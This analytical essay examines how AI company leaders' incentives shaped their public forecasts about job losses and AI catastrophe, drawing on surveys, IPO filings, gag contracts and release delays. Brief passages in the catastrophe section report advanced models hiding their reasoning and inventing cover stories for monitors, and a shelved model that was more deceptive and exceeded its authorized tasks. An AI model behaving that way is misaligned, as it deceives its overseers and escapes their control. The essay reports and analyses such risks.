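Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, said in February 2026 that AI would fully automate the tasks of white-collar workers such as accountants and lawyers within 12 to 18 months. In a podcast released on June 8, he said he had meant that AI would help people complete tasks, Mousicos reports. The clarification may be honest, since a task can be automated without eliminating the job, but "fully automated" usually means that no person does the task.

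Mark Zuckerberg of Meta predicted in January 2025 that companies would probably have an AI that year that could work as a mid-level engineer, and that they would eventually need fewer people to write code. By July 2026 he was saying that "in theory there should be more jobs" if businesses raised people's productivity faster than they automated work (PYMNTS's *Tech CEOs Walk Back Dire AI Job Loss Predictions*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report). Two months earlier Meta had cut about 8,000 jobs. It said it wanted to be more efficient and to offset its spending on AI infrastructure, according to Tech Brew. If so, Meta's spending on AI contributed to the layoffs, whether or not software could do those employees' work.

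In June 2025, Amazon said AI would soon shrink its corporate staff (Fortune, 2025). When it laid off 16,000 people in January 2026, it gave a different reason, saying it wanted fewer layers of management.

Companies kept cutting jobs while their leaders' talk became more cheerful. This mismatch may be a sign that the leaders were shading the truth, but the reasons for the layoffs are hard to determine. According to the analysis of AI and jobs published by Brookings, a Washington think tank whose donors include technology companies, a chief executive can blame AI for a layoff more proudly than admit to having hired too many people after the pandemic. A company may exaggerate AI's role in its layoffs, or it may hide that role by blaming bureaucracy.

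Private remarks would be better evidence of what executives believe. In 2025 Axios reported that other leading AI executives had privately told its reporters they shared Amodei's concern. Axios didn't name them, but if the account is right, some of the optimism companies expressed in public that year went beyond what their executives believed. Gizmodo's *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI* hints at the same gap in 2026 with the word "Publicly" in its title, but no one has published private remarks from that year that would show it.

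### Why the message changed

David Autor, an MIT labor economist, offered two explanations to The Wall Street Journal. The executives may have noticed that the labor market was not changing as fast as they had expected, or they may have realized that it was "simply bad business" to say that their product would destroy the economy. PYMNTS reported both explanations, but Tech Brew reported only the second, which made Autor sound more cynical than his full comments did.

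The employment data fit Altman's change of mind better than Amodei's. Altman said he had expected visible losses by 2026, and there were few. But Amodei's forecast window runs from May 2026 to May 2030. Suppose a reader gave his forecast a 50 percent chance of being right and thought the spike in unemployment, if it came, was equally likely at any time in the five years after the interview. Even if he was right, there was an 80 percent chance of a quiet first year, so that year should lower the reader's estimate only to about 44 percent. The quiet year counts for somewhat more if losses would build up slowly, because there would have been earlier signs.

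Customers plausibly influenced both men. Each gave his most reassuring account of the year at a bank or beside a banker, and banks buy AI. Reuters lists Commonwealth Bank among the companies that have announced they are replacing some jobs with AI, so its chief executive had his own reasons to welcome the reassurance. Altman also distinguished himself from "some of the companies in our space" that talk about a jobs apocalypse, which seems to refer to Anthropic, his main rival.

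Public opinion added to this pressure. In July the Pew Research Center reported that 49 percent of Americans were "very concerned" about AI's role in the economy. Tiku describes an Anthropic advertising campaign that month in which a user asks what it would mean to work if AI took almost all the jobs. Lichtenberg suggested that Amodei's softer tone might reflect Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon and its difficult relations with regulators.

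Rogelberg emphasized that OpenAI and Anthropic were each planning to sell shares at a valuation of about $1 trillion. The timing initially seems to suggest a link between these plans and the companies' statements about job losses.

| Date in 2026 | Steps toward a share sale | Statements about jobs |
|---|---|---|
| May 5 | | Amodei stresses the Jevons paradox |
| May 26 | OpenAI is weeks from filing | Altman says he was "pretty wrong" |
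| June 1 | Anthropic files confidentially | |
| June 8 | OpenAI says that it has filed confidentially | Suleyman softens his forecast |
| About June 11 | | Amodei warns of enduring job loss |
| October 26 | Anthropic's prospectus becomes public | |

The June dates come from Anthropic (2026), Wehner's *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026) and Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026). If the planned share sale had made Amodei more reassuring, he would probably not have proposed new taxes on AI companies ten days after Anthropic filed for it. Suleyman and Zuckerberg also softened their messages, although Microsoft and Meta went public long ago, so planned share sales cannot be the general cause. Both companies do still have shareholders and customers to please.

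It is unclear which message would help sell the shares. A trillion-dollar valuation makes more sense if AI will do a large part of the world's paid work, so "pretty wrong" might disappoint an investor. Amodei spoke to bankers in May and policymakers in June, and the difference in audience explains the changes in his remarks better than the timing does. Bankers want to hear that the product will make their staff more productive, while legislators will not pass wage insurance if they expect the problem to solve itself.

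### What Anthropic told investors

American companies must publish a prospectus before they first sell shares to the public, and investors can sue them if it contains false statements or leaves out important facts. Anthropic's prospectus is public, but OpenAI filed confidentially in June, so readers cannot yet compare its description of the risks with what Altman told the bank.

The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, found that the section lists job displacement only as a possible cost to Anthropic. It mentions overreliance on AI once and doesn't mention the loss of workers' skills. Chakravorti, the dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School,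 wants the company to publish a second statement about the harms to everyone else, and recommends a register of such harms that he maintains as a starting point.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a broader warning from Anthropic that AI could "concentrate power and wealth" in ways that harm society. These warnings don't show how likely the company's managers think mass unemployment is. A warning without a probability carries little legal risk and protects the company if someone later sues, so lawyers have reason to include every danger they can think of. A promise in a prospectus that few people will lose their jobs would be much more informative, because the company could be held liable if it proved false.

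One of the risks Anthropic listed for investors is that its own public statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation". That risk gives its executives a reason to say less about those dangers. By the company's own account, then, Amodei's warnings in June exposed it to legal risk, even if they also made its product sound powerful.

### The survey of chief executives

The accounting and consulting firm EY regularly asks chief executives how they expect AI to affect their workforces. In January, EY (2026) reported that the share expecting their AI investments to reduce headcount had fallen from 46 percent in January 2025 to 24 percent in December 2025. In May, EY (2026) reported that 20 percent expected AI to reduce hiring, down from 46 percent in 2024.

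PYMNTS reported this as a fall from 46 to 20 percent in the share who expected "major job losses", but EY's releases do not mention major losses. EY's two measures also differ, since a company that stops replacing people who retire has reduced hiring without dismissing anyone. The fall from 46 to 24 percent is the safer comparison.

EY, which advises companies on adopting AI, said in its May release that chief executives were trying "to unlock value rather than reduce headcount", a message its clients would want their employees to read. KPMG, another consultancy, found that more chief executives expected cuts when it asked about a longer period. According to Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026), 35 percent of chief executives in KPMG's 2025 survey were planning AI-related reductions in some areas over the next two to five years. KPMG's American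 head, Tim Walsh, also said that most companies could not yet see a return on their AI spending. If that is why chief executives expect fewer cuts, the cuts may come when the software starts to produce a return.

### Economists inside the companies

In December 2025, WIRED reported that, according to four people close to the matter, OpenAI had become reluctant to publish work on AI's economic harms, and that this had contributed to at least two departures from its economics team. One of those who left, Tom Cunningham, had written to colleagues that the team was caught between doing rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocacy arm.

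OpenAI replied that its economists did rigorous work, including on possible disruption, and that it had widened the team's scope since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji. After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that the company should build solutions as well as raise problems. That is a reasonable aim for a business, but it is also a reason to hold back true findings about problems that have no solution yet.

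OpenAI's April 2026 study of American workers counts in the company's favor, since OpenAI publicly put 18 percent of jobs, roughly 28 million, at relatively high risk. Outsiders cannot tell, however, what it left unpublished. Pamela Mishkin, who left OpenAI in May, made a different complaint to Tiku. She thinks AI companies concentrate on a future in which every worker is automated and neglect less dramatic harms, such as worse jobs.

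In the summer of 2026, Google hired the economist Alex Imas of the University of Chicago, and Anthropic hired two more, Chad Jones of Stanford and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia. All three are on leave from their universities, so they keep the authority of a professor while an AI company pays them. Jones also joined a Federal Reserve task force on AI, and Anthropic says he did so as an independent expert. Molly Kinder, a former Brookings researcher who runs an organization on AI and work, told Tiku that she expects the recruits to press for more published data, but that the public will lose something if they cannot speak freely.

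Their earlier research does not suggest that the companies were simply paying for optimism. Amodei credited Imas, among others, with the argument he used beside Dimon. But Korinek's paper with Donghyun Suh, which Anthropic cites in its policy framework, shows that wages could collapse if machines learned to do every task, and also describes conditions in which wages keep rising. An economist who has modeled both outcomes is useful to a company that issues both warnings and reassurance about jobs.

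Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, took a calmer view in July than its chief executive, Dario Amodei. McCrory wrote that he did not "see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market" and did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher within a year. Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, treats this as a rebuttal, but McCrory's forecast runs to the summer of 2027 and Amodei's to 2030, so both could be right.

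McCrory took a risk by contradicting his chief executive, which is some evidence that he believed what he said. But his conclusion was good news for a company about to sell shares, and Anthropic may benefit from having one person warn legislators and another calm customers. His argument depends partly on Claude usage data, which he used to identify the workers most exposed to AI. The unemployment figures came from the government, so readers can check them.

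### Employment evidence to December 2026

A SIEPR brief reviewing research up to July 2026 concludes that AI's effect on total employment is probably small. Between 2022 and 2026, unemployment rose by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. In a Census Bureau survey, only 5 percent of firms reported that AI had affected their employment, and as many reported gains as losses. A large Danish study found that AI was changing workers' tasks but not their hours or earnings.

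Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford used records from the payroll company ADP to compare workers of different ages in the same occupation. They found that after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, employment fell among young software developers and customer service staff, while it held steady or grew among older workers in those occupations.

The main question is whether AI caused the decline in hiring in exposed occupations. The decline began before ChatGPT was released. The Federal Reserve had started raising interest rates in March 2022, and companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for other explanations, they found no notable decline until 2024. That weakens the claim that AI reduced hiring in 2022 but makes it more credible that AI caused the later decline, since the software was much better by then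 and more firms were using it.

Two Google employees, Zanna Iscenko and chief economist Fabien Curto Millet, wrote one of the papers that blame interest rates. The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank that the technology investor Sean Parker helped to found, published it. Google gains if readers blame the Federal Reserve, but Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh and his colleagues found a similar pattern. Other researchers can also check the timing of job advertisements.

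Researchers and journalists who describe AI's effect on work may lean toward alarm because they can see how exposed their own jobs are. Their jobs were less exposed to factory robots. Brookings calls this "narrator's bias."

The most positive result comes from Ramp, a financial technology company, and Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data. They found that employment at companies that adopted AI grew by about 10 percent over the next two years, mostly at those spending the most per employee. Ramp provides corporate cards and earns fees when customers spend, so it benefits when companies believe that buying AI goes with growth. The customers it studied are also disproportionately technology firms, as Ramp acknowledges in describing its AI adoption data.

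A growing company can afford more software, so the growth may have caused the AI spending. Like the research on individual factories with robots, Ramp's study does not count jobs at competitors that lost business. Its figures may be accurate for its customers' employment, but they do not measure AI's effect on jobs across the economy.

Revelio has also published less welcome findings. In the spring Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, used call centers as an example of work that survives automation, because cheaper calls mean more calls. In October Revelio reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that employment had fallen 5.3 percent from its December 2023 peak. The decline coincided with the spread of chatbots, which does not prove that they caused it, but call centers no longer support Slok's argument.

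The largest estimate of missing jobs came in November 2026, when the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to the Axios article *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall came from a lack of hiring, not from layoffs, and the two groups named AI as a possible cause.

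Groups whose business is studying work get more attention when they report a large gap. The size of this gap depends on the trend, which assumes that white-collar employment would have kept growing at its old pace despite higher interest rates and the end of the 2021 hiring spree. If those would have slowed growth anyway, AI's share of the 1.5 million could be small.

But the finding also reveals a weakness in the reassuring studies. The government's survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. A graduate who has never had a job is not assigned to any occupation, and a graduate who takes a café job counts as employed in work that AI barely affects. Neither graduate would raise unemployment among exposed workers, the measure that both McCrory and the Stanford brief rely on.

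Hiring freezes were also the expected first step. In Axios's 2025 account, companies would stop opening new jobs, then stop replacing people who left, and only then replace workers with AI. But raising American unemployment from about 4 percent to 10, the bottom of Amodei's range, would mean some 10 million more people out of work. Even if AI caused the whole shortfall of 1.5 million jobs, it would account for about 15 percent of that increase, with almost three and a half years of his forecast left.

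## Warnings and reassurances about AI catastrophe

The executives who talk about jobs also discuss two much larger dangers: AI could help someone build a biological weapon, or it could become so capable that people lose control of it. Neither has happened, so nobody can check the forecasts against an outcome, and people often argue about motives instead. Some critics accuse AI companies of playing down the danger so that they can keep building, while others accuse them of exaggerating it.

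### The two accusations

The accusation that AI companies play down the risk of catastrophe often comes from their own staff. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had just resigned as joint head of OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that employees with direct knowledge of unreleased models feared executives would choose profits over safety. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the course of AI, wants the government to have the power to block dangerous models (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). He expects serious problems with such a power but prefers it to letting the companies judge their own work.

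David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made the opposite charge in October 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had written an essay calling AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (404 Media). Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He meant that Anthropic was frightening governments into rules that would hurt startups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Sacks has since left the White House post, but he repeated the charge in August (Fortune, 2026). As a venture capitalist, he has his own reasons to dislike rules that might burden startups.

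Both accusations can be true of the same company. Since it wants to impress investors without alarming legislators, its most profitable message is that the danger is serious but a careful company can control it. Consultancies similarly do best by forecasting disruption that their clients can survive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote both that the industry must slow down at "this most treacherous stretch of the journey" and that, with the right choices, "we can make" the risks "very small".

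Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, commented that Amodei "has to take this position". Anthropic's strategy is to build the most capable AI models and pull its rivals toward better safety practices by example, which makes sense only if good practices can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Amodei does need this claim, but that doesn't make it false. Lifland's objection is more useful because it concerns the claim itself. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

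Sacks's charge can be checked against Amodei's proposals. Amodei wants laws requiring frontier companies to assess risks, admit outside evaluators and wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve later ones. Those rules would bind Anthropic before any startup, though they would also make it more expensive to become a frontier company. He also wants states to be free to pass tougher laws, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they have followed the rules. A company writing rules for its own benefit would usually want compliance to protect it from lawsuits.

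The government also acted against Anthropic itself on June 12, 2026, when it suspended foreigners' access to two of the company's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. If Anthropic's warnings were meant to get its competitors regulated, they had not worked well by then.

Other critics say that warnings of catastrophe are advertising because they make the product seem impressive. OpenAI invited this suspicion in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It released the model that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organizations because of its skill at hacking. Two months later the research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*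 and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. So the warning had a real basis, although it may have exaggerated part of the danger.

### What safety groups and skeptics stand to gain

Nonprofits that study catastrophic risk depend on donations, and donors prefer to fund large problems. Their researchers' careers also depend on the subject seeming important. But not all of their incentives favor alarm. Many safety researchers hope to work at an AI company, and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds much of the field, was an early investor in Anthropic.

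Both camps also have books to sell. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run a research institute in Berkeley, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think people overestimate AI, published *AI Snake Oil* in 2024. An author known for a strong position would lose readers by abandoning it. Still, Yudkowsky was warning about AI in the 2000s, when the subject attracted very little money or attention, so the market for such books can't explain why he started.

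Knowledge may divide experts on AI catastrophe more than money does. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety research were also the least worried about catastrophe. Studying the subject may make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to study it, and those who find the arguments silly stop reading.

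Selection can strongly affect a group's risk estimates even when nobody is paid. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who came to an event at Harvard about the risk that AI will cause human extinction or permanently take power from humanity. Before the event, their median answer was between 40 and 60 percent. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced in between, but most of the gap probably comes from who chooses to attend such an event. An organization that recruits from this kind of audience will have many people who sincerely hold high estimates.

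### Estimates by employer

The 5 percent figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers with papers at leading conferences. The median was 5 percent both for respondents in industry and for those in universities. If working for a company made researchers much more relaxed or much more alarmed, the two medians should have differed.

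People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so two groups can share a median of 5 percent and still disagree somewhat. The industry group also includes many people who do not work at frontier companies. The wording of the question affected answers more than the respondent's employer did. When Grace and colleagues asked specifically about humans failing to control advanced AI, the median rose to 10 percent, although losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. The survey is also three years old. Grace said in July 2025 that results from a newer round were due soon (AlexChalk, 2025, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*).

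Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics. The interviews covered the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI designs better AI, which then designs even better AI. The academics were more skeptical than those at frontier companies that this would lead to explosive growth.

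Company researchers have a stake in that belief, since a company on the verge of explosive growth is worth a great deal. They also see unreleased models that academics do not. Either could explain the gap between the two groups, and the rapid progress of 2026 has made the company researchers' view look more plausible than it did when they were interviewed. The sample is too small to say more. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, ten of whom they found through personal contacts and recommendations. They were also working in a training program for AI safety researchers. This may partly explain why 20 of the 25 called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks.

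Superforecasters, people with excellent scores in past forecasting contests, have less of a career stake in AI. In a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1 percent, and the median expert put it at 6 percent, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The gap may suggest that experts exaggerate the dangers they study, although the superforecasters earned their scores on questions that resolved within a few years, which may have prepared them poorly for judging risks through 2100.

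Superforecasters were more worried than experts about a nearer-term risk. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70 percent and the median expert 62 percent, compared with 35 percent for the general public. If experts were exaggerating the risks of AI to help their careers, superforecasters should have given lower estimates than experts on this question too.

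| Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, with no date | Median 5% |
| Experts, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, at some time before 2100 | Median 2% if AI advances slowly, 10% if it advances rapidly |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from any cause by 2100 | Median 1% |
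| Experts, 2022 | Extinction from any cause by 2100 | Median 6% |

Two groups of experts can disagree a good deal even when neither consists mainly of company staff. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 separate risks. The experts put the chance that dangerous AI capabilities alone would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 at 21.5 percent, with catastrophe defined as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 62 percent chance of a major harm event of any kind by 2050, meaning one that killed 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. They thought that if such an event happened, there was a one in four chance of its coming by 2031, which implies a chance of roughly 15 percent by that year. Saeri's experts gave a higher probability to a single category of risk with a much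 higher threshold for deaths.

Each expert in the study by Saeri and colleagues estimated only the risks in their own specialty. People who have spent years studying a danger have reasons to think it is large, but they also know the most about it. Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which uses AI heavily, paid for the study and reviewed its design, but the findings were not reassuring.

### Conditions on speaking

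Outsiders often judge a company by what its former employees say about it. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize it. Those who refused risked losing company shares they had already earned, and those who signed were forbidden to reveal that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign, though he believed he would lose shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

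Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, that he had not known about the threat, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that contained the threat and had his signature. OpenAI told former employees it would not enforce the promises. In July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included such a promise, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

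Such promises make silence almost useless as evidence of good safety practices. Suppose ten people leave a company. If its safety practices are bad, each has a 30 percent chance of criticizing them in public, and if they are good, each has a 5 percent chance. All ten will stay silent 60 percent of the time at the good company but only 3 percent of the time at the bad one, so silence is about 21 times as likely at the good company. If a contract stops nine in ten of the critics, silence from all ten is only 1.3 times as likely there. Someone who did not know about the contract would still take the silence as strong evidence that the company's practices were good.

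This is the clearest case of incentive bias in the dispute over AI catastrophe, and it favored reassurance. OpenAI did not need to persuade anyone to say anything untrue. It is hard to know how much the public missed, because some of the people who signed probably had no complaints when they left.

Some people keep quiet even when no contract requires it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said he left Google in 2023 so that he could discuss the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google". He added that Google had acted very responsibly. Hinton had also recently changed his mind about how soon AI might surpass people, so comparing his statements from before and after he left does not isolate Google's influence.

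People who leave also gain new incentives. Leike joined Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, within weeks of his complaint. Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, which needs people to take its forecasts seriously. But he refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when refusing seemed likely to cost him most of what he owned, so his alarm is very hard to explain as a career move.

People inside the companies seem to be more worried in private than in public, though they express concern in both settings. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills reported that many employees no longer thought their companies' most powerful models could be released safely. Some said that advanced models had hidden their reasoning or invented cover stories for the people monitoring them. In public, Altman has praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits, and Anthropic's head of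 alignment (the work of making models behave as intended) has written that development is becoming too fast to keep safe. Mills's sources are a small fraction of the staff, and worried employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter.

Many more people have signed a milder warning. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. They wrote that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A limit on every company would hurt each one much less than a limit on it alone, and might benefit those already ahead. The signers also asked only for the means to slow down, not for a slowdown, so signing required little sacrifice.

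### Two delays

Companies can also show what they believe by giving something up. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

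OpenAI dropped a planned release despite fierce competition and admitted something unflattering about its product, as a sincere company would. But a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so a company that cared only about money might have shelved it too. The wait was also short, since OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The episode is good evidence that the company's tests can stop a release. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that customers liked using but that was dangerous to the world.

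Anthropic's delay came earlier in a model's development. Amodei wrote in his November essay that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He said the delay would give the company time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. There had been no security incident. He called six weeks "very substantial", since American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

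Lifland and his colleagues estimated that the six-week wait would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thought was slightly too low. The delay is much shorter than six weeks because research continues while the company waits. Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimated that if the company kept this up, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, several times the delay from the six-week wait that made the headlines.

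If his estimate is right and six weeks without pretraining slow Anthropic's progress by only a few days, the company sacrificed less than Amodei implied, though it may still lose sales if its next product arrives late. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to safety work. That could set Anthropic back more than the pause, but outsiders will find it harder to check.

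There are also commercial reasons for the delay. Better security protects Anthropic's most valuable property. Amodei also wrote that many recruits join the company because of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, noted that the essay appeared less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. The timing has more than one possible explanation. An executive trying to sell shares by looking responsible would have published before the sale, while one afraid of alarming buyers would have waited until after it.

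Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not. The two delays support a similar conclusion, that both companies will accept a modest loss for safety but neither has yet accepted a large one.

### Why they keep building

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, have put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10 to 25 percent, and that all three keep building AI. People without AI companies give similar figures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Hinton at 10 to 20 percent and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, at 20 percent. These estimates are second-hand and their definitions of catastrophe vary, but they give no sign that company heads exaggerate the danger to sell their products,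 even though continuing to build might suggest that they don't believe their own figures.

Someone could sincerely believe that AI might cause a catastrophe and still keep building it. Suppose a chief executive thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if the company closes and rivals carry on, and 18 percent if it stays and sets a good example. Staying would then seem safer, even though an 18 percent chance is appalling. Amodei makes this kind of argument, writing that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, and that Anthropic can reduce the risk compared with a world in which it did not exist.

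If incentives bias the heads of these companies, they probably affect those two points of difference more than the 20 percent. The claim that their own company makes the world safer justifies their salary, shares and work, and nobody can check it by observing a world without the company. Every chief executive in the race can believe it, but they can't all be right, since each new competitor also gives the others a reason to hurry. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's attempt to lead encourages others to race.

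The evidence is much thinner for people outside the companies. Selection probably raises the estimates heard from safety organizations, as it did at the Harvard event, but that doesn't show that donors have changed anyone's mind. The evidence about skeptics is mostly individual cases. Yann LeCun, who put the risk below 0.01 percent, was chief AI scientist until late 2025 at Meta, which had an interest in the public agreeing with him. He then left to start a company built around a different kind of AI from the one behind chatbots, which gives him a new incentive to doubt that chatbots will become dangerously capable.

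## How much of the error was due to incentives

In each of the seven cases, someone with a stake in a claim made it in public, and several of the claims proved badly wrong. The table below sorts the cases by how well the evidence connects the main speaker's stake to the claim. The evidence comes from comparing interested speakers with independent ones, what a speaker said before and after the stake changed, what speakers said in public and in private, and what they said and did.

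| Speaker | Stake | Claim | Outcome | Test | What it showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts at underwriting banks, 1990s | Bonuses from clients' share sales | Clients' shares were worth buying | Internet shares collapsed from 2000 | Independent speakers; public and private words | Their picks did 18.4 points worse over a year; Merrill's emails contradicted its ratings |
| Rating agencies before 2008 | Fees from the sellers of securities | Mortgage securities were very safe | Moody's downgraded 83% of its top-rated ones from 2006 | Before and after (on company bonds of the 1970s) | Standard & Poor's ratings rose once companies paid for them |
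| International Federation of Robotics, 2011 to 2013 | Members' robot sales | Robots had created 8 to 10 million jobs | Independent studies range from job losses to no clear effect | Independent speakers | A large gap, mostly from counting jobs that would have existed anyway |
| Heads of AI companies on catastrophe | Sales, shares and freedom to build | A careful company can keep the risk small | Unknown | Independent speakers; private words; conduct | OpenAI's contracts silenced leavers, but industry and university researchers gave the same median risk |
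| Heads of AI companies on jobs, 2025 and 2026 | Customers, investors and lawmakers | Job losses may be smaller than feared | Few losses so far | Private words; conduct | Unnamed insiders described more worry than companies expressed in public |
| Consultancies, 2013 to 2017 | Advice to worried clients | Machines threaten a large share of jobs | Mostly not yet due | Independent speakers | Independent estimates ran from 9% to 47%, on both sides of theirs |
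| Economists paid by Iceland's Chamber of Commerce | Fees | The banks were sound | All three banks failed in 2008 | Independent speakers | Observers without a fee made the same mistake |

A low place in the table means the evidence is weak, but the bias may still have been large. A prosecutor published Merrill's emails, but researchers have no comparable evidence for the consultancies.

The gap of 18.4 points in the first row applies only to companies that had just gone public. Lin and McNichols (1998), in *Underwriting relationships, analysts' earnings forecasts and investment recommendations*, studied public companies that were selling more shares. The underwriters' analysts again gave more favorable recommendations than outsiders, but investors who followed the underwriters' analysts did no worse than those who followed outsiders. Lin and McNichols suggest that better access to information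 may have made up for the bias.

Speakers with something to gain were sometimes right. The manufacturers' association was right about total employment in 1955, while the Triple Revolution group, with much less to gain, was wrong. Disinterested people also made some of the worst mistakes. Cambridge University, for example, put money into Landsbanki's savings accounts.

In four of the cases, people who knew better or had doubts did not speak publicly. Network engineers could see that internet traffic was not doubling every 100 days, Landsbanki kept its economists' warning private, the IMF played down its directors' doubts, and departing OpenAI employees signed contracts that limited what they could say. Comparing the statements of people with and without a stake misses this, because it leaves out everyone who said nothing.

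Banks paid analysts partly for winning clients, so paying them differently might have changed what they wrote. Iceland's chamber could choose economists whose usual methods suited it, so a different fee would probably have changed much less there.

### Drug trials

Medicine has the largest body of controlled evidence, because researchers have run thousands of trials on similar questions and usually disclose who funded them. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared studies funded by a product's manufacturer with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

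Sponsored studies reported favorable results 1.27 times as often as independent studies (margin of error 1.17 to 1.37) and favorable conclusions 1.34 times as often. If 50 of every 100 independent studies reported favorable results, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

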